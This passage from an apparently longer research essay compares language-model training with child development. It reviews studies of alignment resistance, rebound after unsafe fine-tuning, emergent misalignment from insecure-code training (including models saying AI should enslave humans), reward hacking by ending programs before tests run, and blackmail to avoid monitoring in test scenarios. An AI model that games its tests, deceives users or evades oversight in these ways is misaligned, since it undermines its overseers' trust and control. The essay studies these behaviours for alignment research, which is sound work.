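Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opposes immigration in 5% of its answers (odds of 1 to 19) and that opposing answers now earn one point more than supportive ones. If β is 1, opposition rises to about 12.5%. If β is 0.2, it rises to about 89%. The formula works like Bayes' theorem for the young animal judging its surroundings, with β setting how much each piece of evidence counts. When the researchers lowered β in their experiments, stances moved further. A model with a heavy penalty resembles a slow learner only because of a training setting.

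The best evidence of resistance came when the researchers reversed the preference labels to favor the opposing answers. DPO then moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. The earlier fine-tuning had made it easier to move the model in one direction than the other. However, DPO also measures each change against the starting model, so this result again combines the model's own resistance to change with the effect of a reference point that the developers chose.

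### Do models spring back?

An earlier study, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), claimed that models resist such changes by nature. Its argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by giving priority to the most plentiful text. There is far more pretraining text than text used to teach good behaviour.

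From this they derive that when a little new training disturbs a model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as the later safety training, the fit to the safety examples should worsen about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end and pulled, where the weak spring stretches much more than the stiff one.

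The argument depends on the quantity of data, not the order of training, because the proof treats the model as if it had compressed all the datasets together. If a model learned a few thousand safety examples first and then a trillion words of ordinary text, the same reasoning would favour the ordinary text. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that early values last because they came early. It also assumes that the model is still being trained to compress its pretraining text, but most fine-tuning leaves that text out, so forgetting it does not directly increase the training loss.

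Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by saving three copies of a model during fine-tuning, after one third, two thirds and all of the examples. They then trained the earlier copies to imitate the later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training error was lower when the later copy imitated the earlier one. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1, on errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.32.

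The results are impressively consistent, but they have another explanation. A later copy has already been in the earlier state, and relearning something is often easier than learning something new. The speech networks relearned German faster for this reason, although German was not the language they had learned most recently. The backward training also returned to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model.

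In a second test, the researchers looked for rebound. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. In both tasks the fall was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models, and in copies of one small model saved later in pretraining.

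The models with more training on safe examples ended up less safe, which is surprising because one might expect them to keep part of their lead. But the later examples were unsafe, so they directly trained the models to give unsafe answers. A fall in safety after such training doesn't show that the models were returning to an earlier state. A better test would use later examples unrelated to safety and measure whether the models still became less safe.

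In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They ranked the examples by gradient, or how strongly training on each one would change the model's weights, and trained copies of two models on different selections of 3,000. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after this training.

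| Training examples | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained versions than training on examples with middling gradients did, which supports the idea of springing back. But when Bach and colleagues checked whether the large-gradient examples pushed the weights toward those of the pretrained model, they found only modest correlations, and they call that evidence preliminary.

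The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, whereas the models tended to answer at length. Some of what the later training undid may therefore have been a style that post-training had taught together with refusing harmful requests. The three selections were the same size, so the amount of later training can't explain the differences between them. The kind of change in behavior that the examples trained mattered a great deal.

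### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, researchers found that a small amount of late training could change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterward, 20% of the model's answers to eight questions unrelated to code were misaligned, compared with none before the training. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

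These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On a broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. Models also misbehaved more when they had to format their answers as code, which suggests that the new behaviour was still partly tied to the setting where they learned it.

Two results suggest that the effect is not just post-training wearing off and the model returning to its pretrained behavior. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that had never had any post-training. It gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code, so the absence of post-training alone does not explain the misalignment.

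Broad misalignment seems to depend partly on what the code implies about its author. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, GPT-4o learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Code that secretly endangers the user suggests a malicious character, and a malicious character would give bad answers about other things too.

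In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a character inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the model read the same text twice, after describing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, and was present before any harmful training.

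Nadaf then removed this part of the model's activity throughout training on harmful examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the original part to a model not trained on the harmful examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the narrow training uses something the model already has. It fits the finding that a direction for malice appears very early in pretraining, although Nadaf studied a post-trained model and so can't say where the structure came from. However, removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have blocked more than the broad effect. In his tests with code, the educational version also produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure one, the reverse of what the explanation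 predicts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicts how well aligned its answer to each question will be afterwards. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task without the broad harm. Earlier learning helped determine what else the narrow training changed.

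Models differ enormously in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They express each increase as a share of the increase that was possible:

susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

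A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the lowest averages, although Gemma, which averaged 0.079, scored 0.425 on deception. The low averages might reflect better post-training, but the training method adjusted only some of the Qwen model's components, so the harmful examples may have had less chance to change it. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unsettled, partly because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data.

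### Reinforcement learning that agrees, and that doesn't

All of these experiments on emergent misalignment trained models on example answers. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and some evidence suggests that it usually has little effect on a model's conduct. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the company's usual supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating in a programming task. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

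Reinforcement learning changes which features are active inside a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked these features over the course of training. By the end, the set of active features overlapped with the original by 72%, and the final layers had changed most. But the active features can change without any change in values, for example because the model has become better at algebra.

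If reinforcement learning had little effect on Gemini's conduct, that is most likely because it rarely rewarded different conduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) rewarded a model for behaving differently. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass only by exploiting the faulty tests, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it could end the program before the tests ran. The instructions included hints about the available tricks, and within 24 training steps the model was cheating nearly every time.

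The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere. The researchers tested them in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored, or frame a colleague for breaking the law. They combined these results with an automated audit into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning worse behavior. Models from five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models trained on the same problems with sound tests.

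Telling the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in that case prevented most of this. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Similarly, people who bluff at poker don't usually start lying to their friends. But another team found no measurable effect when it tried to reproduce the benefit with other models, so the benefit may depend on the model or the setting.

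Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model this protection before the reinforcement learning. They first trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model took up the idea convincingly, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its scores were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents.

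The model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it. In a further experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions took on those opinions when they learned to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. If they are right, an early association resisted later training, but its persistence made the model's conduct less stable, because once the model cheated, the old association led it to behave badly in other ways too.

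*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closest to testing whether values taught earlier withstand a later reward for violating them. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward violations of it, such as answering requests the model should refuse. Some of what the model had learned earlier survived, but it did not stop the model from learning the bad behaviour, even when the researchers kept rewarding it for following the constitution. The values came from post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether values from pretraining would have held up better.

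Failures in a finished model are harder to interpret. A model that goes beyond what its users have authorized may have lost an earlier value during training, but it may also never have learned to respect such limits, or have learned to do so only in simpler tasks. To show that training eroded the value, researchers would have to give the same tests to copies of the model saved before and after that training.

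### Comparing a model's training with a childhood

Comparing pretraining to childhood and post-training to adult life works for some causes of persistent values but fails badly for others.

The comparison between children and language models is weakest on plasticity. A child's brain becomes less changeable on a timetable that nobody chose, while developers set a model's learning rate at every stage and can raise it again at any time. Jose and Stastny used a rate ten times as high for reinforcement learning as for the earlier training on documents. The nearest equivalent to raising the rate in an adult would be giving a drug like those that restored social learning in mice. If late training changes a model easily, that is little evidence about whether a forty-year-old could change as easily, and if the model hardly changes, the training settings may be the reason.

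Pretraining also differs from deprivation. The children in Bucharest lacked an adult who came when they cried. A model in pretraining is trained to imitate an enormous amount of text, including the words of saints, swindlers and people arguing with each other. It can then continue text in any of these voices. When fine-tuning quickly gives the model a steady manner, the training may be selecting one of these voices rather than overturning a value the model held. Very few children learn to imitate everyone before they develop a manner of their own. The networks trained on blurred images are a closer analogue of deprivation, but they had no values to study.

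Reinforcement learning provides a closer parallel. A model can earn a reward only for something it does, like the boy who never asks for help. Reinforcement learning also usually starts from the existing model and penalizes straying far from it (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026), so what the model already tends to do affects what it can learn.

Suppose a model admits that it can't solve a problem in one of every 10,000 attempts, and training consists of eight attempts at each of 100 problems. The chance of even one admission during training is about 8%, so a large reward for honesty would probably have no effect, and the model's bluffing would look fixed. If the model admitted failure in one of every 100 attempts, it would do so about eight times during training, and the reward could start to work.

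Developers can get round this simply by showing the model examples of the missing behaviour in supervised fine-tuning, or by hinting at it in the instructions, as Jose and Stastny did with cheating. The young monkeys that clung to Harlow's isolates did something similar by starting the contact that the isolates would not. It is therefore worth trying examples before concluding that a model's value resists reinforcement.

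As Bloom points out, people choose much of what they learn from. Models mostly don't, because they can't leave their training environment or look for a more agreeable one. A model's answers affect which rewards it gets, but the developers choose the problems and write the rules. If a model's early disposition lasts because training keeps rewarding it, it lasts because of the developers' choices.

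The woman who was bitten by a dog can't learn much from friendly dogs while they still frighten her. A model's reward is different because its training score ordinarily comes from outside, and nothing the model learned earlier can make a high score count as a low one. This could change when developers use a model to judge its own answers. A model that already approved of cheating might then give itself good marks for it, just as the man who hated tomatoes kept disliking the ones he ate.

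The comparison is more useful here, since later learning builds on earlier learning in both people and language models. The structure that Nadaf found was already in the model, and a few thousand bad examples were enough to bring it out. Something similar may happen when a person takes one dishonest job and comes to think of himself as a dishonest man, though nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same. Researchers can test the idea directly in models by making two copies with identical weights, rewarding them for opposite things and comparing the results, which is a better-controlled experiment than even identical twins allow.
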